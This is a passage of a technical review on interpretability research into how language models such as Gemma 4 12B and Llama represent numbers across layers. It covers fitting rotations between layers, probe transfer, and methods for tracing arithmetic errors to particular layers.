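When a probe trained at layer 5 fails at layer 12 but a probe trained at layer 12 succeeds, layer 12 may represent numbers in the same arrangement rotated into new directions, or in a different arrangement. A researcher can correct for a rotation once and keep using the old probe, but would have to study a different arrangement from scratch.

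### Why similarity scores cannot tell

RSA and CKA, the usual scores for comparing representations, give the same result whether a code has stayed in place or rotated. To see why, put the hidden states for a set of numbers into a matrix X, with one row per number, and subtract the average row. Linear CKA, the simplest version of CKA, uses only the table XXᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of rows. If another layer has the same code rotated by Q, its matrix is XQ, and its table is

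(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

because QQᵀ is the identity for every rotation. The two tables are equal, so CKA gives the maximum score of 1. RSA compares tables of distances, and ordinary distances between rows depend only on the same products.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) gives an example with four points: (2, 1, 2, 1), (2, −1, 2, −1), (−2, 1, −2, 1) and (−2, −1, −2, −1). A rotation that mixes the first and third coordinates turns the first point into (−0.4, 1, 2.8, 1). Linear CKA between the original and rotated points is exactly 1, and RSA with cosine distances also shows no difference. But the rotation flips the sign of the first coordinate in all four points, so a probe that classifies points by that sign would get every point wrong.

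Whether RSA ignores rotation depends on the measure of distance, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Correlation distance, for example, first subtracts the average of each vector's own coordinates, and a rotation can change that average. A rotation can therefore lower the RSA score, but the size of the drop does not measure how far the code has rotated.

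Some similarity scores ignore rotation by design. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a score should not change when a representation is rotated or uniformly scaled. This is reasonable for two separately trained networks, but Klabunde and colleagues add that it makes no sense where the axes have a fixed meaning. Two layers of one model share their axes, so such scores discard the information that a test of shared coordinates needs.

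### Fitting a rotation

To tell a rotated code from a different one, researchers can fit the rotation and check whether it works on new numbers:

1. Find the directions that carry the number at each of the two places, A and B. These may be two layers, or one layer with two kinds of input.
2. Measure direct reuse, which is how well A's directions work at B without any change.
3. Take pairs of training numbers. For each pair, record how the hidden state changes along these directions when one number replaces the other. This change is the displacement Δz.
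4. Fit one rotation Q and one scale α that turn the displacements at A into those at B.
5. Freeze both, and test them on numbers that played no part in the fit.

The fit minimises

Σ ‖Δz_B − αQΔz_A‖², with QᵀQ = I

The condition on Q ensures that it preserves all lengths and angles, though it also allows a reflection. The solution has a closed form. If the rows of the matrices A and B contain the displacements, the singular value decomposition AᵀB = UΣVᵀ gives Q = VUᵀ. The scale α is the sum of the singular values in Σ divided by the total squared length of the displacements in A.

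Held-out numbers matter because these maps have many free parameters. In 22 dimensions, a rotation has 231 free parameters and an unrestricted linear map has 484. In a whole hidden state of 3,840 dimensions, a rotation has about 7.4 million. An unrestricted map of that size, fitted to only a thousand numbers, could match almost any two arrangements, even with the labels of one shuffled.

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026), a study of how prompts change hidden states, fits a series of maps, each with more freedom than the last. Applied to number codes, the simplest map that works on held-out numbers would show what has changed:

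| Simplest map that works | What it implies about the number code |
|---|---|
| No change | The coordinates are the same |
| Constant shift | The code has moved as a whole, without turning |
| Rotation and one scale | The geometry is the same, in other directions |
| Rotation and a scale for each axis | Some waves have grown relative to others |
| Unrestricted linear map | The distances between numbers have changed in a more general way |
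| Small neural network | The form is new, for example binary digits instead of clocks |

A random rotation should also fail. If it works as well as the fitted one, the test is too easy.

A rotation may not be enough, because a later layer's weights could adapt to a stretched code as well as to a rotated one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* still gives one reason to expect rotations. Language models normalise the length of the hidden state before each block reads it, and rotations preserve length, while stretching some directions more than others does not. Between different models, fitted rotations recovered 81% to 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. If a rotation does slightly worse than an unrestricted linear map, the gap is therefore weak evidence of a different code.

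### Text and images in Gemma 4 12B

Juan and colleagues' comparison of text and images is the most complete test of this kind on a number code. They compared input types and operations at layer 43 of 48 in Gemma 4 12B, but did not compare layers. The four conditions were addition and subtraction, each presented as text and as images, with all operands and results between 0 and 99. Text and images enter the same residual stream, so it makes sense to ask whether their number codes lie in the same directions.

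For each condition, DAS, the search for directions that control the answer, found 22 directions at the last token before the answer. Swapping values along a condition's own directions produced the complete predicted answer in 69% to 86% of cases. The table gives the other results as a percentage of this effect, where 0% means no better than random directions.

| Method | Text to image, addition | Text to image, subtraction | Image to text, addition | Image to text, subtraction | Mean |
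|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | 30.3% | 53.4% | 59.9% | 69.2% | 53.2% |
| Rotation | 53.1% | 81.1% | 70.4% | 82.8% | 71.8% |
| Rotation and scale | 79.1% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 91.4% |
| Scale alone | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Random rotation and scale | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Unrestricted linear map | 88.9% | 99.3% | 100.1% | 97.0% | 96.3% |

A single rotation and scaling works nearly as well as an unrestricted map, so text and images share most of the geometry that controls the answer. The gap between the two maps is widest for additions transferred from text to images, where the geometry seems to match less well.

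The scale matters because displacements are shorter when the problem comes from an image. The fitted scale is about 0.65 from text to images and 1.28 from images to text. If the match were perfect, each scale would be the reciprocal of the other. An imperfect match makes both too small, but their ratio still implies that image displacements are about 0.7 times as long as text displacements.

The result for scaling alone is only weak evidence that the code has rotated. Each DAS search starts from randomly chosen axes, so the first of the 22 axes for text has no particular relation to the first for images. Scaling alone pairs them anyway, which amounts to applying a random rotation, so it would probably fail even if text and images used exactly the same directions. The result for direct reuse is better evidence that the directions differ, because direct reuse uses the residual stream's own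 axes.

Direct reuse and the fitted rotation also test different things. Direct reuse edits the image run along the directions learned from text, using values from other image runs, so its 53.2% measures how well those directions work on images. The rotation method edits the image run along its own directions, by amounts calculated from text, so its 91.4% measures how well the arrangement of the numbers matches between text and images.

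#### Unseen numbers and output digits

The 91.4% comes from expressions that were not in the fit, but their numbers could have been. If 17 + 35 was in the training set and 20 + 32 in the test set, the fit had already used the result 52. Juan and colleagues held out numbers, not just expressions, in a separate test, but it compared positions in the hidden state without changing the answer.

The codes could look alike simply because the model is about to write a digit in all four conditions. To rule this out, the researchers designed a test that excludes the directions the output layer uses to distinguish digits. The output layer distinguishes the ten digits along nine directions, so they split each set of 22 directions into nine that carry all of its overlap with this digit readout and 13 that have no overlap with it. They then fitted scaled rotations between the 13-dimensional parts, using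 80 of the 100 possible results.

For the other 20 results, the nearest match after rotation was the correct number 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Random sets of 13 directions that the output layer cannot read reached 38.3%, and shuffling the labels reduced the score to 5.2%. The shared geometry therefore isn't just a by-product of writing the same digits. On a second model, Ministral 3 14B, the same test gave 93%, but random directions reached 72%, so its number geometry is spread more widely through the hidden state.

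But a close geometric match is not enough to control the answer. When Juan and colleagues kept only the best-matched directions, the predicted displacements became accurate with far fewer directions than the swaps did. The swaps needed 16 to 19 of the 22 directions to reach 95% of the full effect on the answer. A researcher who judged the rotation by its fit alone could easily keep too few directions.

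### Running the test between layers

Direct reuse between layers 8 and 12 would mean swapping values from layer 12 along layer 8's directions. A scaled rotation fitted on training numbers would then carry edits from layer 8 to layer 12, as in the rotated swap described earlier. This rotation is easier to fit than one between text and images in one respect, because a single run passes through both layers and each displacement at layer 8 has an exact counterpart at layer 12.

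The researcher should also run DAS twice at layer 12, from different starting points, and try one set of directions in place of the other. If this recovers only 80% of the effect, reusing directions directly between layers is unlikely to do better, so a score of 75% between layers would be close to the maximum.

With more than two layers, separate rotations might each fit well and still contradict one another. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which studies how models choose between specialised sub-networks, addresses this with a joint fit. It finds one rotation Q_ℓ for each layer ℓ and one common template M that minimise

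Σ ‖X_ℓQ_ℓ − M‖²

For 15 middle layers, the joint fit uses 15 rotations, while separate fits use one for each of the 105 pairs. If the joint fit predicts held-out numbers about as well as the separate fits, all 15 layers share one geometry. Juan and colleagues made a similar comparison for their four conditions. The joint fit identified 74.8% of the unseen numbers and the separate fits 73.4%.

Researchers have fitted rotations between layers for other purposes. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) fits a rotation from each layer to a target layer on training data, then applies it to validation data. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) studied small 12-layer models and fitted each rotation to the hidden states of ordinary text, without using the concepts he wanted to track. The rotations still predicted how the concept directions moved from one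 layer to the next, with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming the directions stayed fixed. The concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer.

Oskin's method would be useful for numbers too. If a rotation fitted to other words also corrects a number probe, much of the residual stream has rotated between layers, and the number code has rotated with it. If only a rotation fitted to numbers works, the number code has rotated separately.

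A rotation will not explain every change. In the last layers of Oskin's models, the best rotation captured only 38% of the change, because those layers mostly added new content to form the prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that a rotation accounts for most of what a fixed linear map can predict from one depth to another, but the first layer reshapes the stream three to five times as much as any later layer. If this also holds for the number code, a rotation could only partly repair the failed transfer between the embeddings and the middle layers.

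Large rotations are common for concepts other than numbers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tracked 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 models, and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where it takes shape. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees, while estimation error alone would have given a cosine of about 0.970. We therefore could not have assumed that the number code would be stable in the middle layers of the Llama models.

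### Different quantities at different depths

A later layer may also hold a different quantity, as in Llama's months task. Juan and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma 4 12B when they followed text problems through its layers.

In additions and subtractions, earlier layers contain only a weak signal of the result. The last digits of the results are hardly separated at layer 34, begin to form a circle at layer 35, and form a clear one by layer 38. The wave directions overlap most with those in neighbouring late layers at layers 42 to 44. A result probe from layer 43 would therefore fail at layer 30 mainly because the model has not yet computed the result, which no rotation could correct.

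Multiplication is more complicated because the model passes through intermediate values. To calculate 47 × 6, for example, one can first multiply the units, 7 × 6 = 42. The 2 is the last digit of the answer, and the 4 carries over. The tens then give 4 × 6 + 4 = 28, and the answer is 10 × 28 + 2 = 282. The researchers looked in the model for the values that correspond to 42, 28 and 282 in each problem.

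Swapping the units product, here 42, had its clearest effect around layer 36. The directions that control it there gradually lose alignment with those that later layers use for multiplication. The tens value, here 28, has a weaker but longer-lasting influence. At layer 43, the directions for the final product are closest to those for the tens value. The product also becomes more precise with depth. Its rough size is readable at layers where a probe often cannot yet pick out the exact number.

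Related quantities can also share directions. The units product 42 and the answer 282 have the same last digit, so they have the same position on a clock of period 10. The number 28 on that clock has the same angle as 280 on a clock of period 100. Juan and colleagues found the corresponding overlaps between the directions of the waves. A probe for the answer's last digit might therefore give correct readings at a layer where the model has only calculated 42, and the transfer would look successful even though the two layers held different numbers.

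#### From a stored result to digits

Juan and colleagues combined two answers in one hidden state to find where Gemma keeps the second digit of an answer while it writes the first. For example, they took the nine directions tied to the digit readout from a problem with the answer 52, and the other 13 from a problem with the answer 57. The model still wrote 5 first, with a probability of about 97%. In 77.6% of such cases, its top choice for the next digit then came from the second answer (here, 7).

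The 13 directions therefore hold a number that the model uses one step later. At that step, the researchers compared the edit's effect on the digit-readout directions with the effect of a real change of answer. The cosine between the two changes was 0.11 at layer 44, 0.72 at layer 45 and 0.85 at the last layer. Attention had retrieved the stored result from the previous token, and the late layers had turned it into the directions that choose the digit.

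The jump at layer 45 may not show where the model normally begins this conversion. The edit came after layer 43, so it could not affect anything earlier layers had stored. An edit at an earlier layer might have shown an earlier start.

#### What this means for a single code

Štefánik and colleagues describe a representation that is "universal throughout their computation". Their transfer tests support this for numbers in the text, read at the number's own token in the middle layers. The findings from Gemma's late layers are compatible with those results, because they concern a different model and numbers that it calculates at the last token. But they show why the claim shouldn't automatically extend from operands to intermediate values and answers. A model could use one code for every operand, directions that change across the steps of a multiplication, and a third set of directions for the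 answer.

Some evidence suggests that copied and calculated numbers have similar codes. Juan and colleagues asked Gemma to repeat a number and compared the hidden states with those for calculated answers. After a fitted alignment, the nearest match was the correct number 65.1% of the time, versus 57.9% for the same comparison between arithmetic tasks. However, they read both codes at the last token, when the model was about to write the number. To include operands, researchers would have to fit a rotation from an operand at its own token to a result at the last token, and test it on numbers left out of the fit.

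### A visible wave may not be the code in use

The sinusoidal code may be a poor guide to what a model uses to produce its answers. Gemma's results form a clear circle, but the 11 directions that best match the waves recover only 23% of the effect on its answers, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

The comparison somewhat favours Llama, because the 11 directions are chosen from 16 in Llama and from 22 in Gemma. But Juan and colleagues found the same contrast when they set the waves directly to a new number. The intended number became the top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama, but in Gemma the rate was about 5%, which is close to chance.

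Gemma's other 11 directions don't hold the whole code either, since swapping them alone recovers only about 7% of the full effect. The two halves' separate results add up to only 30%, and the full effect appears only when the researchers swap both together. This may be because each half holds part of the number, and an edit to one half leaves the old number in the other.

A wave probe could therefore transfer perfectly between Gemma's late layers and still reveal little about the code that controls its answers. The waves could also stay in place while the rest of the code changed. In models like Gemma, researchers should fit rotations to all the directions that control the answer, not only those where they can see a circle.

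### Successful transfer doesn't prove identical coordinates

Probes can also work after a representation has rotated. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (October 2026) trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in four base models. He then applied them unchanged to a chat model and a distilled model derived from each base model. The distilled models had been trained further on text from a stronger reasoning model. The study compares models rather than layers, but in both cases the representation may have rotated relative to the one the probe was trained on.

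The direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet on the main test set, the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, from starting values of 0.88 to 0.93. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

If the two groups formed equal, round clouds and only the direction between them turned, by an angle θ, a fixed probe would keep a share cos θ of their separation. For the distilled models, this predicts 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation may have occurred in directions that don't affect the probe's output, which would be consistent with this result. Tsatsos treats the result as an exploratory finding from only four model families.

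A linear probe calculates w · h, so changing the hidden state h at right angles to w does not change the probe's output. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, generalise this to sets of probes. For any set, the changes that none of the probes can detect form a subspace, and successful transfer gives no information about that subspace. A wave probe with 500 directions, in a hidden state of 2,048 dimensions, cannot detect changes within a subspace of at least 1,548 dimensions.

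The same thing happens between the layers of one model. In the persona study, Gilg and colleagues found that the late preference probes worked well at one another's layers, even though the cosines between their directions were as low as about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees. In Gemma, a probe trained on the results of additions worked well on subtractions and vice versa, although the directions of their waves aligned only weakly at layers 42 to 44.

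For a number code, the kind of rotation matters as well as its size. If a period-10 clock turns within its own plane, a probe that relies on that clock alone misreads every digit once the turn exceeds 18 degrees. If the whole clock instead tilts by 60 degrees into dimensions the probe doesn't read, the probe detects a clock half the size, since cos 60° is 0.5, but with every digit still at the right angle. The probe therefore still reads every digit correctly, unless noise obscures the smaller clock.

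This tilt would matter much more for an intervention. If a researcher swaps 5 for 7 along the old directions, the probe reads 7. But a later layer that reads along the new directions gets a mixture weighted 25% (cos² 60°) on 7 and 75% on 5, so the model may go on calculating with 5. Researchers can detect such a tilt by measuring what share of the variation between numbers at the later layer lies along the earlier layer's directions. That share is 25% here and would be close to 100% if the coordinates were identical.

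## Tracing arithmetic errors to particular layers

If layers share a code for numbers, researchers can compare readings from different layers to look for where a model lost the right value. Suppose a model answers 54 when asked for 7 × 8, and one fixed probe reads 56 after layer 20 and 54 after layer 21. Layer 21 must then have moved the hidden state along the directions the probe reads. With a separately trained probe for each layer, the same readings would be harder to interpret, because the probe for layer 21 might just be worse at recognising 56.

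In the abstract of their October 2025 preprint, Štefánik and colleagues present error tracing as one of the main uses of a shared code. But tracing errors requires probes for results, and their transfer tests covered only operands. If each layer has its own result probe, as in their steering experiment, a difference between two layers' readings could come from either the probes or the model.

### From probe readings to a suspect layer

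Štefánik and colleagues traced errors in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a problem and record the hidden state after every layer.
2. Read the result from each hidden state with a sinusoidal probe.
3. Measure the distance between each reading and the true answer.
4. Flag a layer if the reading was right after the previous layer and is wrong after this one.

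For 84 ÷ 7, for example, the probes might read 30 after layer 3, the correct answer of 12 after layer 4, and 14 from layer 5 on. If the model then answers 14, layer 5 is the likely source of the error. In division, layer 5 changed a correct reading to a wrong one in over 10% of cases.

The result probes were close to 100% accurate for addition and subtraction and less reliable for multiplication and division. Their accuracy also differed greatly between problems the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that a model's accuracy may depend on how well it maintains the sinusoidal code. A simpler possibility is that the model never computed the right result for the problems it got wrong, in which case a probe couldn't find it however good the code was.

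The distance in step 3 needs a baseline. If the true answers are spread evenly from 0 to 999, guessing at random gives an average distance of about 333, and always guessing 500 gives about 250. The distance could therefore fall from 333 to 250 without any information about the problem.

Measuring error by distance also gives more weight to the slow waves, which carry a number's rough size. Suppose the true answer is 742 and the reading changes from 942 to 739. The distance falls from 200 to 3, but the last digit goes from right to wrong. Distance can hide this kind of error, and Levy and Geva found that errors often affect individual digits. Reporting the error on each clock or digit separately would show which part of the number a layer changed.

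### Right at some layer

For many of the model's wrong answers, a probe had decoded the right result at some layer. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the model often reaches the correct result internally without outputting it. They highlight three of the four operations. The text below explains how the last column of the table is calculated.

| Operation | Errors with a right reading at some layer | Chance of a lucky hit per layer that would give the same share |
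|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 56.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplication | 26.3% | 1.1% |
| Division | 94.4% | 9.8% |

The difficulty is that "some layer" gives the probes 28 chances to be right. If a probe had an independent 10% chance of hitting the right answer by luck at each layer, the chance of at least one hit would be

1 − 0.9²⁸ ≈ 94.8%

which is almost exactly the share for division.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how many hits were lucky. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their readings are far from independent. If the 28 layers behaved like seven independent groups of four, the same 10% chance per group would produce at least one hit in only 52% of cases. The 10% figure is also much higher than the 0.1% that blind guessing among a thousand numbers would give. At 0.1% per layer, the chance of at least one hit is under 3%.

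A probe that can only narrow the answer to between 50 and 59 will still pick the right number about a tenth of the time. So the model may have represented the answer only approximately at every layer, even when a probe picks the right number.

A probe is also more likely to be right by chance when some answers are more common than others. There are 7,053 exact divisions of a whole number from 1 to 999 by a whole number, and 999 of them have the answer 1, because every number divided by itself gives 1. A probe that always predicted 1 would therefore be right about 14% of the time on problems drawn evenly from this list. Researchers can avoid this by sampling the answers evenly, as Štefánik and colleagues did when they plotted the output representations for addition and multiplication.

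Three controls would show how much of the 94.4% could be due to chance. Researchers can first calculate how often a probe would succeed using only the frequency of each answer. They can then assign each problem another problem's answer and count how often the probe's readings match it in at least one layer. Shuffling the answers this way preserves their frequencies and the similarity between layers. Finally, they can choose a layer using one set of problems and measure the probe's accuracy at that layer on another set, so the probe has only one chance to be right on each problem.

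Shuffled answers are usually far from the true ones, so they don't rule out that a probe picks up only the approximate answer and sometimes matches the exact one by chance. To check for this, researchers could count how often the probes read the true answer plus one. If the probes read 13 at some layer about as often as 12 on problems whose answer is 12, then reading 12 at some layer is little evidence that the model had computed the answer.

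### Removing the suspected layers

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the flagged layers cause errors by removing them from the model one at a time. For multiplication and division separately, they chose the three layers that most often turned a correct reading into a wrong one. Accuracy improved in four of the six cases.

In multiplication, only removing layer 4 helped. It raised accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%, which cut errors by 26%. In division, removing layer 5, 9 or 11 reportedly cut errors by between 27% and 64%.

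If the division figures are reductions in errors, deleting a single layer raised accuracy from 5.9% to between 31% and 66%. The initial error rate was 94.1%, and cutting it by 27% leaves 68.7%, while cutting it by 64% leaves 33.9%. The percentages could instead describe relative gains in accuracy, which would put the new accuracy at only 7.5% to 9.7%, but the multiplication figure is clearly a reduction in errors.

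A model that gets 90% of multiplications right but only 6% of divisions may be failing partly because of the form of its answers, for example by writing a decimal where the test expects a whole number. Removing a layer could change that form and raise accuracy even if the layer had never damaged a result. Comparing the wrong answers before and after the removal would show whether this happened.

The model got 9.62% of the multiplication problems wrong, and the probes recovered the correct result from at least one layer in 26.3% of those. Counting these problems as correct would raise accuracy by 2.53 points to 92.91%, exactly the accuracy reported after removing layer 4. The match may be a coincidence, since removing a layer and probing the layers are different experiments. Rerunning the removal with the published code would still be worthwhile, and could also clarify the division figures.

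Both versions of the preprint give the same percentages for layer removal, but the revised one gives them less prominence. Štefánik and colleagues moved the analysis to an appendix and added the caveat that the number of correct readings in the lower layers is "negligible", which limits how widely the method applies. The abstract of the ACL version no longer mentions tracing errors to layers, only that strengthening the sinusoidal structure can reduce arithmetic errors.

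The caveat particularly affects the evidence that layer 5 causes errors. Suppose that the probes read the right result after layer 4 in only 20 of 1,000 problems, and that two of these readings turn wrong after layer 5. If the 10% is a share of the right readings at layer 4, these two are enough to produce it, yet fixing them would raise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. If removing the layer raises accuracy by much more than that, something other than the broken readings must explain the rise.

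Štefánik and colleagues justify removing layers by pointing to the shared code, which lets later layers read a number that skips a layer. But a model can tolerate the loss of a layer without a shared code, because the residual stream still carries the earlier layers' output to the later ones. Researchers should also remove each of the other layers in turn. If removing layer 7 or 13 helps division just as much, we learn little from the flags on layers 5, 9 and 11.

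A narrower test would undo only what a layer did to the number. If the columns of R are the directions that carry the result, researchers could replace the hidden state after layer ℓ with

h′ = h_ℓ + RRᵀ(h_{ℓ−1} − h_ℓ)

This restores the earlier value along those directions and keeps everything else the layer added. Researchers don't need to know the right answer to do this, as they would to steer the model towards it. But the two layers must use the same coordinates for results, which researchers would have to establish first.

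### Does a result appear early or gradually?

In the main text of their revised version, Štefánik and colleagues write that results emerge early. In the appendix, however, they describe the model as "gradually refining" its answer across layers, because the average distance from the true answer falls step by step.

The two descriptions can both be true, because a smooth average can hide sudden changes. Suppose that in each of ten problems, the reading is off by 100 until some layer corrects it completely. If one problem is corrected at layer 11, another at layer 12, and so on up to layer 20, the average distance from the correct answer falls by 10 per layer, although no single reading improves gradually. Plotting each problem separately would show whether its reading improves gradually or jumps at one layer.

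Studies of other models mostly find the result in late layers. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, trained probes on each layer of Qwen3-4B and found a jump in accuracy at layer 24 of 36. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, examined the hundreds digit of sums in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Hidden states for different digits were not clearly separated at layer 15 but formed a visible circle by layer 25. The accuracy of their best probes rose with depth and levelled off in the last four or five layers.

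In a study separate from their work on four-layer models, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) used early decoding, which turns the hidden states of intermediate layers into next-token predictions. The models recognised arithmetic tasks early but produced the correct result only in the final layers. Early decoding may miss a result that the model has computed but not yet converted into the form the output layer needs, so it tends to place the result in a later layer than a probe does.

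These findings make a correct reading at a very low layer suspicious. When Llama 3.1 8B solves calendar problems, the sum appears only around layer 18 of 32. Llama 3.2 3B may work differently, but if it forms results at a similar relative depth, it would not yet have computed a division's quotient at layer 4 of 28. In that case, a correct reading at layer 4 would probably be luck, and layer 5 could not have destroyed the quotient.

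### How the choice of tool changes the verdict

A value can also seem lost because the method for reading it is poor. Štefánik and colleagues showed this with numbers too long for one token, such as 123456789, which Llama 3 splits into 123, 456 and 789. They placed numbers of two to six tokens in BBC news articles and tried to read every part of each number from the hidden state of its last token alone.

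In Llama 3.2 1B, the sinusoidal probe recovered the immediately preceding part with 99% accuracy, so in the example it would almost always find 456 in the hidden state of 789. Tuned Lens, a widely used general tool, reached at most about 50%.

At each layer, Tuned Lens learns an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that translates the hidden state into the form the model's output layer expects. It then applies that output layer to get a score for every token. Each map is trained to imitate the model's final prediction. The method makes no assumption about how numbers relate to one another, so what it learns about 455 and 457 may not help it read 456. It also has to convert the number into the output layer's code, which differs from that of the middle layers. A researcher who relied on Tuned Lens might conclude that the model had lost much of its information about the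 earlier part of the number, when nearly all of it was still there.

Models also store earlier tokens this way in ordinary text, where Tuned Lens recovered some preceding words. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the mechanism seems more common and more accurate for numbers.

Recovery gets worse as numbers get longer. It drops quickly for numbers of more than three tokens (a billion and above) and is close to zero for the fifth token back. The model may still have access to the beginning of a long number, because the earlier tokens keep their own hidden states and attention can fetch information from them. If a model makes a mistake adding two twelve-digit numbers, researchers would therefore have to probe every token of both numbers before blaming a layer for losing part of one.

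### Detecting an error without locating it

Sun and colleagues tried to predict whether an answer would be wrong, which is less ambitious than finding the layer responsible. They asked Gemma 2 2B to add pairs of three-digit numbers and probed the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. They used 800 problems, half of which the model got wrong, and considered only the hundreds digit, where the model made most of its errors.

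Researchers trained one set of probes to read the digit the model was about to write and another to read the correct digit. Both sets were over 90% accurate in the deepest layers. A simple error detector reports an error when the two readings disagree. The best detectors were right in 90% to 95% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

A probe for the correct digit might have learned to add the operands itself, even if the model had not worked out the answer. Sun and colleagues tested this by training probes on layer 5 to read the operands' digits, and these probes were 88% to 100% accurate. Probes for the correct sum still performed poorly at such early layers, so access to the operands was evidently not enough for them. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that in deeper layers the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result. This weakens the idea that the model has a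 finished correct answer and then discards it.

Without further training, the detectors were also about 85% accurate on the intermediate steps of word problems that require only addition. Sun and colleagues then used one detector to decide which of 685 steps the model should redo. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were correct. With the best prompts, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

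These results come from sets in which about half of the answers are wrong. If only 5% of a model's steps were wrong, a detector with 90% accuracy on both correct and incorrect steps would flag a tenth of the correct ones, and only about a third of its flags would be real errors.

The detectors also don't show which layer caused an error. They perform near chance in early layers and better in later ones, but an early layer could copy an operand inaccurately, and the mistake might become detectable only once the model has computed the sum.

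### Why right and wrong answers can coexist

Wen and colleagues offer an explanation for why probes can find both the right answer and the wrong one in the same hidden state. They had Qwen3-4B solve 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers, and focused on the final layer. Most of the wrong answers they describe are off by one in a single digit, which they attribute to the carry from the columns to the right.

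In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. The tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 hundreds. Wen and colleagues call this value the carry potential, Φ. Rounding it down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6.

In their model, the network has only a noisy estimate of Φ:

Φ̂ = Φ + ε

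where ε is random noise with an average of zero. With a potential of 1.51, small errors are harmless. With a potential of 0.98, an error of just 0.03 pushes the estimate over 1 and adds a carry that should not exist. Mistakes should therefore be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare in between, as Wen and colleagues observed.

When a hidden state lies near the threshold between two digits, the output layer may produce 7 while a probe with a slightly different boundary decodes the correct 6. The probe can recover the right answer because the state is close to it, without the model holding a separate, correct copy.

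The same could happen from layer to layer, although Wen and colleagues mainly studied the last layer. If a state stays close to a threshold, small additions by several layers could switch the reading from 6 to 7 and back. The tracing procedure would flag every layer where a right reading turns wrong, even if each one only added a little noise. Recording how far the probe's score for 6 exceeds its score for 7 would show whether a layer caused a large change or a small one that happened to cross the threshold.

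### Which part of the number goes wrong

Multiplication errors seem to follow a different pattern. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, from single-digit problems to products of three-digit and four-digit numbers. When they fitted the noisy-carry model to Qwen3.5-2B's answers for products of two-digit numbers, it predicted the errors worse than a constant error rate would.

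They found instead that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits usually have the same parity (odd or even) as the correct ones. This was true of 92.7% of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, so the model was far more likely to write 4 or 8 for a 6 than 5 or 7. But in the ten thousands and hundred thousands columns, most errors were off by one, as in addition.

Bolton and colleagues calculated their baseline from how often the model writes each digit in each column. For the tens column, the baseline is 44.4%, the same as picking a wrong digit at random, because four of the nine wrong digits have the right parity. For the units column, it is 79.1%, because most products are even and the model writes mostly even digits there. The observed 89.8% in the units column is therefore only 10.7 percentage points above the baseline. The "some layer" shares need the same kind of baseline.

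The parity pattern could narrow the search for errors. A digit's parity and its remainder after division by 5 together determine the digit. A wrong digit with the right parity must therefore have the wrong remainder, so the fault should lie in the waves that distinguish remainders modulo 5, and the wave of period 2 should be intact. Researchers could track the two kinds of wave separately through the layers. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers and left such probing to future work.

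The pattern may also be limited to certain models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the model used in the layer-removal experiment, the share was 45.2%, no better than chance. Its overall accuracy on these problems was 25%, compared with the 90.38% Štefánik and colleagues report for their own multiplications. Bolton and colleagues included products of up to seven digits, whereas the probes in the central study decoded results from 0 to 999. An explanation of errors on one set of problems may therefore not apply to the other, even in the same model. Multiplication is even harder to trace because it involves intermediate values.

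### Finding a layer and changing its output

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) tries to connect mathematical errors to layers by studying solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote a minus instead of a plus while calculating a determinant, a single number derived from a square table of numbers, and answered 323 instead of 83.

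They replayed such solutions and measured, after each layer, how strongly the model favoured the sign it had written. In five model families and two tasks, this preference peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70% to 100% of the errors. It usually peaked just as late when the sign was correct. These layers therefore write signs in general, and the late peak doesn't show that they are the source of the errors.

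To test cause and effect, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose the layers and a sign direction. They fixed their predictions and pass criteria before looking at 2,253 new cases, and report that 23 of 29 checks passed. In Llama 3.3 70B, subtracting the sign direction changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs into plus signs on a calculus task. Subtracting random directions or intervening at other layers did not have this effect.

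The same intervention also made correct minus signs wrong, though in Llama it changed none of the 72 correct plus signs. It therefore pushes the model towards plus rather than correcting errors in general. If the researchers had tested it only on wrong answers, it would have looked like a general correction.

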